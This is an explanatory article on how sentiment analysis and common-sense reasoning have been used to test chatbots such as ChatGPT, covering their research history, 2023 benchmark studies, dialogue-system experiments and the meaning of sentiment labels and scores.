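# Sentiment Analysis and Common-Sense Reasoning as Tests for Chatbots

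## Where the two tests come from

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding what attitude a text expresses, usually by sorting it as positive, negative or neutral. Common-sense reasoning is the task of drawing conclusions from everyday knowledge that most adults have and seldom state, such as that a person who arrives first at a locked office needs a key. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had worked on both tasks for decades, for other purposes, before today's chatbots existed. In 2023 many of these researchers used both to test how well ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, understood people.

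### Chatbots, benchmarks and zero-shot tests

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Training on prediction alone produces a program that continues text rather than one that answers questions. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI got its models to answer questions. Its model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 45 terabytes of text. For the successor, InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited 40 people to write examples of good answers and then rank the model's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would like, then adjusted the language model until its answers scored well on that prediction. OpenAI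 trained ChatGPT the same way, with conversations added to the training material.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a scoring rule. Each item is a text to label or a question to answer, and its gold label is the answer the makers count as correct. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) includes an item from a common-sense benchmark about what a person needs to get in the door when first to arrive at work. The options are "earn money", "key", "need money", "badge" and "get out of bed". ChatGPT picked "key". A badge also opens the door at many offices, so it is safer to treat a gold label as the makers' judgment than as the only defensible answer.

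In zero-shot testing, the prompt (the text sent to the chatbot) contains an instruction and the item, with no worked examples. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, told the model to label snippets of text and to reply with exactly "positive" or "negative". They then gave it a line from a film review, "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth", for which the correct label is "positive". Lai and colleagues express the procedure in symbols. The model *G* receives a task description *D* and an item *X*, and returns a reply *R* = *G*([*D*; *X*]). A set of rules *P* extracts the label *Y* = *P*(*R*), which the scorer compares with the gold label.

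Before chatbots, researchers mostly got their labels by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples of a single task. XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020 that is often used as a baseline in this field, works this way. It converts text in many languages into numbers, and researchers train it on labelled items until it reliably picks one label from a fixed list. It cannot hold a conversation or give an answer outside that list. Fine-tuning also lets it learn the habits of the people who labelled that particular dataset, which a chatbot working from a one-line instruction has had no chance to do. When a fine-tuned model beats a chatbot by a few points, some of the margin comes from this extra training.

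"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, though, and the model's training text may have included the test items. Kocoń and colleagues thought this highly probable for 13 of their 25 tasks, but elsewhere in the paper they infer from ChatGPT's low scores that it had probably not trained on most of the datasets. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, and because OpenAI kept its training data secret, nobody outside the company could check which was right. As a better safeguard, the researchers included a Polish dataset that they had not yet published.

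Language models also work far better in some languages than others, because they learn from whatever text exists. Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text it has, which they usually estimate from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up about 46% of the archive and Italian 2.6%, and both count as high-resource because they exceed 1%. Papers disagree on the lower limit for medium-resource languages. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) sets it at 0.01%. Lai and colleagues credit that paper with the scheme but set the limit at 0.1%. Bengali, at 0.093%, is therefore medium-resource in the first paper and low-resource in the second.

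### Sentiment, from star ratings to tweets

Sentiment analysis began as a way to sort texts by opinion. Around 2000, review sites and discussion groups were growing quickly, and firms and readers wanted a summary of what people thought. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tried to get a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They chose films largely for convenience. Reviewers often gave star ratings, which a program could convert into labels and remove from the text, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand.

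Pang and colleagues selected 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, so that guessing would be right half the time. Two graduate students each listed telltale words such as "dazzling" and "awful", and counting those words gave 58% and 64% accuracy. The best learning algorithm reached 82.9% using only which words occurred in a review. Similar algorithms had passed 90% when sorting texts by topic. Attitude is harder to detect from vocabulary because a reviewer can condemn a film without an obviously negative word, for example by wondering how anyone could sit through it.

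In the same year, Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* used no labelled training data. Turney's program scored each phrase by how much more strongly it was associated with the word "excellent" than with "poor", then averaged the scores over the review. It classified 74% of 410 reviews correctly, with 84% accuracy for cars but 66% for films.

Tweets don't come with star ratings that can serve as labels, so Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 2*, paid five online workers to judge each message. The organisers used the majority label and threw out ties. They also merged "objective" with "neutral" because the workers kept confusing the two, which left the three labels that many chatbot tests still use. Before the labelling, they had dropped every tweet without a word that a sentiment dictionary marks as positive or negative, since otherwise the labels would have been too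 unbalanced. The sample is therefore more opinionated than Twitter as a whole. Forty-four teams took part in the competition. The best system for whole messages scored 69 out of 100, compared with 29 for answering "positive" every time. The scores are F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, averaged over the positive and negative classes.

### Common sense, from logic to multiple choice

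Common sense was a goal of artificial intelligence long before anyone had a way to score it. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, presented a paper on the subject at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. In the published version, *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy starts from the observation that programs could already do things that require high intelligence in people, but none could do verbal reasoning simple enough for almost anyone.

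McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. A user could improve its behaviour just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. The definition leaves open how wide that class must be, and a test based on it cannot be marked until that is settled.

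Later researchers got around this by writing questions. Some made puzzles such as the Winograd schemas, in which a reader needs everyday knowledge to see what a pronoun refers to. Others wrote multiple-choice questions. The most relevant set here is CommonsenseQA (2019), which has five options per question and which a second team later translated into 15 other languages as X-CSQA. Multiple choice makes scoring trivial, but it also changes the task, because a model only has to pick one of five conclusions, whereas McCarthy's program had to produce the conclusion itself.

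### The ChatGPT evaluations of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without documentation, as Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) note in *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages*, their study of five European languages. The company still had not published any benchmark results when Bang and colleagues set up their tests in February 2023. The public had only anecdotes, some about passed law exams and others about arithmetic mistakes, so researchers tested ChatGPT on existing datasets.

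At first, researchers tested ChatGPT mostly by hand. Bang and colleagues used the public website, so they tested only 30 to 200 items per dataset. Kocoń and colleagues instead adapted an unofficial program and ran it through as many as 20 accounts. For *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) first pasted in prompts by hand, then scaled up once OpenAI let other programs query the model directly. Lai and colleagues started on 1 March, just after that access opened.

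| Study | Scope | Sentiment data | Common-sense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | 23 datasets, 8 kinds of task | Texts in English, Indonesian, Javanese and Buginese | Three English sets, 30 items from each |
| Laskar and colleagues | 140 datasets, 255,000 replies | English film reviews | Seven English sets |
| Kocoń and colleagues | 25 tasks (23 English, 2 Polish), over 49,000 replies | English tweets, Polish consumer reviews | No general question set; 71 Winograd-type sentence pairs |
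| Lai and colleagues | 7 tasks, 37 languages | None | X-CSQA in 16 languages; fill-in questions in 11 Indian languages |

The headline counts are a poor guide to what we can learn from these studies about the two skills. Bang and colleagues tested both, but their common-sense questions were all in English. Lai and colleagues covered by far the most languages but left out sentiment. None of the four studies ran both tasks across the same set of languages, and Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro set out to fill that gap.

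Sample size matters as well. Bang and colleagues report that ChatGPT got 27 of 30 CommonsenseQA questions right, or 90%. Qin and colleagues gave it 1,221 questions from the same benchmark and measured 73.7%. The two teams used different versions of ChatGPT and different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But with only 30 questions, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between roughly 74% and 97%, so the larger study deserves more trust.

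Qin and colleagues also give a reason to keep the two tests separate. They found that ChatGPT was better at sentiment analysis than an earlier OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 series, but worse at common-sense reasoning. It scored slightly lower on CommonsenseQA and much lower on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, where it got 78% and the earlier model got 93%. OpenAI's changes to make the model more conversational had not improved both skills.

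### Why researchers picked these tasks

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro justify their choice by calling both skills fundamental for conversation. That claim about people and language needs its own argument. The other reasons are practical, and they probably explain more of the tests' popularity than the papers acknowledge.

The items are short, which mattered a great deal when someone had to paste them into a web page. Each answer is also one of three labels or five options, so a computer can easily score it. Kocoń and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have fairly simple and structured expected results, which can be counted and averaged automatically. Open-ended tasks are harder to score this way, as Laskar and colleagues found with summaries of news articles. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference text. On one news dataset, ChatGPT's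 ROUGE score was less than half that of the best specialised system (23 against 48), yet human judges preferred ChatGPT's summaries 92% of the time.

The data was also already available in several languages. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro found theirs by filtering for task and language on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. Pang and colleagues had chosen film reviews twenty years earlier for a similar reason, since the reviews already had star ratings.

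Convenience is not a flaw in a test, but it does not show that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure. An accuracy of 70% on tweets only measures performance on tweets until someone shows that it goes with understanding a person in conversation. Kocoń and colleagues cite an early warning from the developers of InstructGPT, who found that only 18% of the people using GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface gave it the kinds of tasks found in NLP benchmarks.

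### Chatbots since 2023

The ChatGPT of early 2023 took in text, wrote text and usually answered straight away. To make it reason first, Qin and colleagues had to add the sentence "Let's think step by step", which lowered its score on two of their three common-sense benchmarks. Current chatbots reason at length unprompted, accept images and speech, search the web, run code, and work as agents, which are programs that take many steps towards a goal by themselves. OpenAI has long since replaced the version of ChatGPT that the 2023 percentages describe. In November 2023 Bang and colleagues repeated their tests on its successor, GPT-4, and found it generally stronger at mathematical, spatial and multi-step reasoning, but about as good as ChatGPT at common sense and most ordinary language tasks. ChatGPT had already got 80 of the 90 common-sense items right, so this small test left little room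 to show improvement.

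## Why a conversation calls for both skills

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro call sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning "two skills that are fundamental for conversation" without giving an argument or citing a source. The claim may still be right, and other researchers have supplied much of the missing argument and evidence. Grice and Clark explained decades ago why listeners need knowledge that nobody states, and before ChatGPT several teams added one of the two skills to a dialogue system and measured the effect.

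Calling a skill "fundamental" to conversation could mean that conversation breaks down without it, or only that conversation goes better with it. There is a good case that conversation would break down without common sense. The evidence for sentiment analysis is weaker, and most of it supports only the claim that conversation goes better with it.

### What speakers leave out

People usually mean more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher of language Paul Grice explained how listeners work out the rest. He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate, each contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under his four groups of maxims, speakers should give the right amount of information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. When a remark taken literally would break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would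 make it cooperative. Grice called this meaning a conversational implicature.

Suppose a driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers "There is a garage around the corner." The driver concludes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by has said neither, because otherwise the answer would be no help. The maxims give the driver a reason to look for a connection between the garage and the empty tank, but to find it the driver must know that garages sell petrol and that a closed one sells none. A listener who didn't know this would think the passer-by had changed the subject.

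Speakers can safely leave things out only when they can count on the listener to fill them in. They rely on common ground, which the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) defines in *Common Ground* as everything that a set of people know, believe, perceive or assume and also believe they share. In a chapter also titled *Common ground*, from the 1996 book *Using Language*, Clark treats it as a condition of everything people do together, because they can coordinate only on information that they think the others have too.

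Two people can know the same fact without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know her plans, but neither can rely on the other knowing. If she had written to them jointly, Fred could ask Barney "Shall we book a table for three?" and expect him to understand. People treat everyday knowledge as common ground even with strangers. A chatbot has little other common ground with a new user, so it needs common sense from the first message.

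Conversation calls for sentiment analysis because an apt reply has to suit both the topic and how the speaker feels about it. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who announces a promotion. A reply can be on topic and still disappoint, whereas "Congrats! That's great!" acknowledges the speaker's pride. They point out that people often start talking to share a feeling, and that small talk often comes up in conversations with a practical aim. They also cite studies that link a caring attitude to better results in many fields, though many of those studies observed people talking to other people.

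Understanding irony often requires both sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives irony as a familiar example of conversational implicature. An ironic speaker conveys one attitude with words that literally express the opposite. To detect the attitude, the listener has to notice that the speaker can't mean the words literally, which often takes knowledge of the world.

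### One remark, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Great, my flight is cancelled and the wedding is at noon." A program that only counts emotional words counts "great" as positive and "cancelled" as negative, and may well label the message neutral or positive. Most people would see at once that the user is upset, probably because they would infer that the cancelled flight could make the user miss the wedding.

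The user mentions the flight and the wedding together, so the flight was presumably the way to get to the wedding. Weddings start at a set time and are seldom delayed for guests, so a replacement flight may arrive too late. Someone who has booked a flight to a wedding probably wants to attend it. The user is therefore about to miss something important, which hardly anyone would call great, so "great" must be sarcastic and the attitude negative.

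Replacing "flight" with "meeting" reverses the sentiment. In "Great, my meeting is cancelled and the wedding is at noon", the user is pleased, because the meeting would have got in the way. Both versions contain the same emotional words in the same order, so a reader has to know how a flight and a meeting affect someone's plans to label either one correctly. In speech, tone of voice might reveal the sarcasm in the flight version, but a typed message offers few other clues.

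A listener therefore needs common sense to read the sentiment in remarks like this one. *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (Richardson and Heck, 2023) surveys several systems that feed everyday knowledge into a program for detecting emotions in dialogue. One of them, by Zhong, Wang and Miao (2019), combines the words of the conversation with facts from ConceptNet, a large database of statements such as "a dog is a pet".

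Common-sense reasoning also depends on sentiment analysis. A user who had been dreading the wedding might mean "great" sincerely, and would not want a chatbot to find a train. Everyday knowledge gives the most likely reading, but signs of the user's attitude earlier in the conversation can overturn it.

Each skill contributes something different to the reply. A chatbot that missed the sarcasm might answer "Glad to hear it, enjoy the wedding!" One that recognised the frustration but drew no inference from it might offer sympathy and then suggest a flight that lands at two in the afternoon. One that drew the inference but missed the user's mood might give a paragraph on refund rules before a correct list of trains. A good reply would briefly acknowledge the problem, look only for ways to arrive before noon, and ask where the wedding is, since the user has not said.

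### Adding sentiment to a dialogue system

Before large language models, engineers often built dialogue systems from separate parts, so they could add one skill without changing the rest. Engineers can't do this as cleanly with a current chatbot, which learns both skills in the same training. The older experiments are therefore still worth knowing, even though the systems are obsolete.

In *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, Shi and Yu (2018) studied 914 recorded conversations between members of the public and an automated bus information service. They labelled the sentiment of 517 user turns from 50 of these conversations, listening to each turn in context. Of these turns, 254 were neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive, because people are seldom excited about using a bus information service. Two annotators who labelled the same 37 recordings reached a kappa of 0.74, where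 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shi and Yu then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the user's voice, the user's words and events in the dialogue, such as interruptions and repeated questions. It reached an F1 of 0.686 with all three, 0.664 with words alone and 0.596 with only eight counts of dialogue events.

In one experiment, a model learned to choose the system's next utterance from 212 templates. Adding the predicted sentiment raised its F1 from 0.4198 to 0.4261, and the share of conversations in which it got every turn right from 6.05% to 6.55%. The differences are statistically significant but tiny. In one case Shi and Yu describe, after a failed exchange with an annoyed user, the original system repeated its question about where the user wanted to leave from, while the new one added an example of how to answer.

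Their other experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The original reward was 20 points for completing the task, −10 for failing and −1 for each further turn. Shi and Yu replaced the flat −1, wherever the dialogue events gave some sign of the user's mood, with

−5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive),

where each P is the classifier's probability for that label. The best version also took off points for repeated questions and interruptions. It completed 94.3% of tasks, compared with 92.4% for the original reward, and its conversations were shorter.

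The users in this experiment were simulations, so they had no feelings to detect. For each simulated turn, Shi and Yu looked for a real recording from a similar point in a conversation and borrowed its sentiment, but they found a match for only 36% of turns. One version of the system took the sentiment for the rest from randomly chosen recordings. It still completed 93.8% of tasks, achieving nearly three quarters of the full gain, although a system can hardly adapt to feelings that are mostly random. The new reward also penalized long conversations more heavily, because a clearly negative turn lost the system five points instead of one, and that alone may explain part of the improvement.

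The baseline system, which had no information about sentiment, completed more than nine tasks in ten, so a narrow task such as finding a bus does not depend on reading the user's mood. Any stronger case for detecting sentiment has to come from more open conversations.

### Adding everyday knowledge

*Augmenting End-to-End Dialogue Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* (Young, Cambria and colleagues, 2017) tested common sense in open conversation, using exchanges from Twitter. The system had to pick the real reply to a message from ten options, nine of which came from unrelated exchanges. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

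The basic version turned the message *x* and each reply *y* into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and scored how well they fitted together as σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy*). The matrix *W* holds numbers learned from a million real exchanges and a million random pairings, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The extended version also looked up the words and phrases of the message in ConceptNet, which returned about 150 statements on average. It turned each statement *a* into a vector as well, and added the score of the one that best fitted the reply:

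σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + maxₐ *a*ᵀ*W*ₐ*y*).

Using only the best match filtered out most of the noise. Few of the 150 statements are relevant to a given reply, and human judges had rated 15.5% of ConceptNet's statements false or vague.

The extra knowledge raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.5%, a little under a third of the way to the 87.0% that people scored. Young and colleagues call the gains "not spectacular". The test also favoured their method, because they kept only messages that mention something listed in ConceptNet.

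In one of their examples, a message began "bonjour madame", and the extended system chose a reply about improving one's French because its database contained a statement that "bonjour" is a French greeting. Knowing this is closer to knowing vocabulary than to reasoning about flights and weddings. When another message asked what colour shoes would go with a dress, both versions chose the reply "very pale pink or black", although the basic version had no database listing pink as a colour. It had learned the connection from its training text. Today's models have learned from far more text, so a separate database would probably add less.

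A large part of what listeners do is supply conditions that nobody has mentioned, and choosing among ready-made replies also hides this. Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, using commands that state a condition, an action and a goal. In one command, the speaker asks to be woken early if it snows overnight, so as to get to work on time. A sensible assistant would wake the speaker only if enough snow fell to slow the traffic, and only on a working day. These conditions depend on the stated goal, since a light flurry would be reason enough to wake someone who wanted to see snow for the first time. Arabshahi and colleagues collected 160 such commands, and annotators wrote in the missing conditions.

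They distinguish their task from working out implicatures. Grice's passer-by means to convey that the garage is open, whereas the person who wants an early alarm may never have thought about light snow or weekends. This strengthens the case for common sense, because a listener needs everyday knowledge even when the speaker isn't implying anything.

The CORGI system tried to prove that the requested action would achieve the goal. It started from 228 handwritten facts and rules, and when it could not complete the proof, it asked the user a question such as "How do I know if 'I remain dry'?" In a study with 28 participants and ten commands, it solved none of the tasks without the users' answers. With them, it solved 15.6% of the tasks for people new to the system and 35% for four people who knew how it worked.

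*Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor to CORGI that drew on a neural network that generates everyday facts, and offered users a choice of possible explanations. In 288 attempts, CORGI solved 65 commands and the successor solved 23 of the rest, for a total of 31%. These low rates reflect small databases and brittle language processing as much as missing common sense. For instance, CORGI failed when users put two steps of an explanation into one sentence.

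By 2022 chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, and gaps in their common sense showed up mainly on strange input. Richardson and Heck tested two of them, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Google's LaMDA. BlenderBot 3 replied sensibly when a user said their cat had eaten their fish, but it treated the claim that the fish had eaten the cat as equally normal. A smaller version of the model did not question a claim that someone had run 1,000 miles the day before. When a user told LaMDA that their dog liked to paint, it replied that it hadn't known dogs could do that.

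Richardson and Heck call these observations preliminary. They picked inputs likely to cause trouble and did not count how often the models failed. The LaMDA demonstration also cast the model as a talking tennis ball, so playing along with the idea of a dog that paints could be seen as polite. The fish is a better example, because a user who had typed the animals in the wrong order would have wanted the chatbot to notice.

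### What a user's mood reveals about satisfaction

Unlike the experiments above, *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (Kim, Levy and Liu, 2020) used people's ratings of their own conversations. The researchers worked at Amazon, which runs the Alexa Prize, a competition to build "socialbots" that can chat with people about anything for 20 minutes. Customers who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the competing bots, and afterwards Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with it again.

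Kim and colleagues had at least three annotators listen to each of the 14,415 utterances in 952 rated conversations and score it from −3 to +3 for valence (how positive the user sounded overall), activation (how excited the user sounded) and satisfaction with the assistant. For another 6,308 conversations, a model produced the scores from the user's voice and words. Kim and colleagues then averaged the scores over each conversation and compared the averages with the user's own rating. The table gives the rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

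| Average score for the conversation | Correlation with user's rating, human scores (952 conversations) | Correlation with user's rating, automatic scores (6,308 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Perceived satisfaction | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Activation | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A user's sentiment is therefore only weakly related to satisfaction. Squaring a correlation of 0.28 gives about 0.08, so perceived satisfaction accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how users ranked their conversations. Activation is almost no help in predicting satisfaction, perhaps because both delight and anger make people sound excited. Single utterances also predict the final rating poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.11 even when human annotators scored them.

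The ratings themselves partly explain the weak correlations. Kim and colleagues also asked annotators to guess each user's rating, and the guesses correlated with the real ratings at only 0.22. That is slightly below the correlation for averaged sentiment, though with fewer than a thousand conversations the difference could be due to chance. If people who have heard the whole conversation can't tell how the user will rate it, a sentiment score is unlikely to predict the rating either. Users may have judged the bot on how interesting or sensible it was, which their voices didn't necessarily show.

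The study compares users' moods with their ratings, so it does not test whether detecting sentiment makes a bot converse better. A good conversation can put someone in a good mood just as easily as a cheerful person can give a generous rating. Kim and colleagues cite other work in which users gave higher ratings to systems that took their sentiment into account. An experiment can test whether the detection itself produces the benefit by adding only detection to a system.

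### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

A person can see that a friend is upset and still say the wrong thing. If chatbots are similar, one could score well on sentiment analysis but reply poorly. Rashkin and colleagues came close to testing this directly by giving dialogue systems emotion labels and examples of good responses separately.

The researchers hired 810 people in the United States to hold 24,850 short conversations. In each one, one person picked an emotion from a list of 32, described a time they had felt it, and talked about it with a partner who saw neither the label nor the description. The researchers used these conversations to further train systems already trained on 1.7 billion conversations from the discussion site Reddit. Some systems chose from existing replies, using either a small network or BERT, a larger language model from Google. Another generated its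 replies word by word.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the emotion and added its prediction to the start of the user's message, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" As a check, they did the same with a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic. Human raters scored individual replies for empathy from 1 to 5, with at least 100 ratings per system.

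| System | Reddit only | With empathetic dialogues | Plus emotion label | Plus topic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks replies, small network | 2.82 | 3.76 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| Picks replies, BERT | 3.06 | 3.71 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Generates replies | 2.31 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 3.09 |

Real human replies scored 4.19. Examples of empathetic conversation raised every system's score by 0.65 to 0.94 points. For the two systems that pick replies from a stock, much of the gain came from having a better stock. Access to the empathetic replies raised both scores to about 3.4, even without further training.

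The emotion label helped only the BERT system, and the topic label helped BERT at least as much. The small network did worse with the emotion label. Each score has a standard error of about 0.1, so BERT's 0.22-point gain could be chance. The emotion label also barely changed how often a system picked the real human reply from a hundred candidates. For BERT, the rate went from 65.9% to 66.0%.

This is fairly strong evidence that naming an emotion does not by itself produce a better reply. It isn't conclusive, because the classifier had to choose among 32 labels, some as close as "afraid" and "terrified", and a more accurate classifier might have helped more. The systems may also have already detected much of the emotion without the classifier. But the largest improvements came from examples of people responding well, and a test of sentiment labels does not measure how well a system responds.

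A chatbot can also respond to the right feeling but lose track of whose problem it is. One user wrote that their son had failed his exams and that they didn't know what to do. A BERT system with access to the empathetic replies, but no training on them, answered "Oh no! I'm so sorry! I hope you could pull your grade up!" The sympathy was right, but it was no use because the reply treated the parent as the one who had sat the exams.

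### Memory, questions and turn-taking

Conversation also depends on skills that neither test covers. The full-sized BlenderBot 3 showed both tested skills in one conversation and still made mistakes. When a user said they would be playing live music the next day, it correctly inferred that they must be nervous, but it later asked how the show had gone yesterday. It also missed the contradiction when the user, who had mentioned being married for five years, said they had met their wife last year. Common sense is enough to detect that conflict only if the model can still access the earlier statement.

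Memory also matters for common ground. Two strangers start with everyday knowledge, and each message adds to what they can take for granted. A chatbot that loses track of what was added will keep asking about things the user has already explained.

Asking questions is just as basic, because speakers sometimes leave out facts that common sense can't supply. Nobody could work out where the noon wedding is from the message about the flight. Richardson and Heck note that a person who heard about a fish eating a cat would probably ask whether the speaker had mixed up the animals, and that in 1995 researchers were already calling clarification essential for spoken dialogue systems. Commands can require clarification too, and CORGI's success rate on them was zero without help from its users. Clarification depends partly on common sense, since a listener has to notice that something is missing or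 absurd before asking about it, but the speaker also has to understand the question. CORGI's users often misunderstood its questions. One who had asked for a reminder to close the windows before a storm answered a question about keeping the house dry with "if the temperature is above 80".

Turn-taking, or who speaks when, matters most in spoken conversation. Users of the bus information service interrupted it in about a third of their turns. Shi and Yu found that the running total of interruptions was the most useful of their eight dialogue events for predicting sentiment. They also observed that people, especially regular users, tended to cut off long, detailed prompts. A system that talks too long can therefore cause the annoyance that its sentiment classifier detects.

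This is consistent with Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro, who call the two skills fundamental but don't say they are the only ones. It limits what their tests can show about conversation, though. Their chatbot had to label tweets and answer multiple-choice questions that were unrelated to one another, so it could do well without remembering what a user had said, asking what they meant or judging when to let them speak.

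## What the sentiment test measures

Some texts could fairly have more than one gold label. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) gives the example of the tweet "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed." The writer is pleased but thinks badly of Hillary Clinton, so an annotator would choose "positive" when labelling the writer's mood and "negative" when labelling the writer's opinion of Clinton. A chatbot could understand the tweet and still be marked wrong.

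### What the label describes

The polarity of a text is whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tests by what each polarity label covers. A document-level label covers a whole text, such as a film review, a sentence-level label covers a single sentence, and an aspect-level label covers one feature of the thing discussed. Someone who writes "The soup was superb but we waited an hour for it" likes the food and dislikes the service, and a single label for the sentence would lose one of these opinions.

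Labels can also differ in whose attitude they describe, the writer's or the reader's. In several tasks, Kocoń and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict the emotions a text evokes in its reader, whereas the labels in their unpublished Polish dataset describe what the author meant to express. These can conflict: the tweet "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" expresses joy but may well annoy a German reader. To avoid this problem, Mohammad asks annotators what kind of language the writer is using and tells them to ignore whether they agree. They would then label the football tweet positive because of "Yay!" This should make the labels more consistent, but they describe the wording, which is only a clue to what the writer feels.

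The target of an opinion is the person or thing it is about. In stance detection, researchers choose the target in advance and ask whether the writer is for or against it. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". The tweet praises Bush, but if the chosen target is Donald Trump, most readers would infer that the writer is against Trump.

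Mohammad and colleagues had more than 4,000 tweets labelled for sentiment and for stance toward a chosen target, then trained the same kind of classifier on each task. The classifier did markedly better on sentiment. When a tweet gave an opinion about something other than the target, the classifier did little better on stance than it would have by always choosing the most common label. A good score on sentiment therefore doesn't show that a model can identify what someone is pleased or annoyed about. A chatbot needs to do this when a user types "this is hopeless", which could refer to its last answer or to the user's own situation.

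### What "neutral" covers

A text can get the label "neutral" because it states facts, because its praise and criticism balance out, or because nobody can tell what the writer thinks. In their stance questions, Mohammad and colleagues gave annotators separate options for a neutral writer and for a tweet that gives no clue to the writer's stance. Their example of neutrality is "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses". Annotators chose the neutral option for fewer than 1% of tweets, so the researchers merged it with "no clue". The writers of nearly all the tweets in the merged category may therefore have had strong views that they didn't reveal.

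Some tests give mixed feelings their own label. The Polish consumer reviews that Kocoń and colleagues used have a fourth label, "ambivalent", and Mohammad's questionnaire has separate options for language that is partly positive and partly negative and language that is neither. With only three labels, annotators have to label a mixed text "neutral" or decide which feeling is stronger.

Models also differ in how readily they label a text negative. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) compares models on tweets that mention scientific papers. One model, which had been fine-tuned on tweets, labelled 78.3% of these tweets neutral and 7.7% negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed closely with it about the neutral tweets once the prompt defined the categories, but still labelled 13.2% negative. A company that used such models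 to track complaints would find far more with GPT-4o-mini than with the fine-tuned model.

### Emotion categories and scales

Polarity labels group anger, fear and sadness together, although an angry user and a frightened one need different replies. Emotion categories separate these feelings. GoEmotions, a widely used English dataset, has 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". With so many categories, some are very rare. In the test portion that Kocoń and colleagues drew on, the most common label has 1,787 examples and the rarest has six, which is too few to show whether a model can recognise that emotion.

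A valence scale, like the one Amazon's researchers used for spoken conversations, instead gives a number for how positive or negative a text is. In a test with five labels, calling a "very positive" review "positive" counts as the same size of error as calling it "very negative", while on a scale the second error is much larger. *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that used numerical scales in place of polarity labels for each aspect of a review. Valence alone can't separate fear from anger, because both are unpleasant. Adding a scale for how excited the person is doesn't help much, because both are also intense.

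### From labels to a score

Suppose the gold label for the Clinton tweet is "negative" and a model answers "positive". The simplest score, accuracy, counts this as one mistake:

accuracy = correct answers / all items

The other common scores start from each label separately. Precision is how often the model is right when it uses a label, and recall is how many of the items with that gold label it finds:

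precision = correct uses of the label / all the model's uses of the label

recall = correct uses of the label / all items with that gold label

The mistake on the Clinton tweet lowers the precision of "positive" and the recall of "negative". F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

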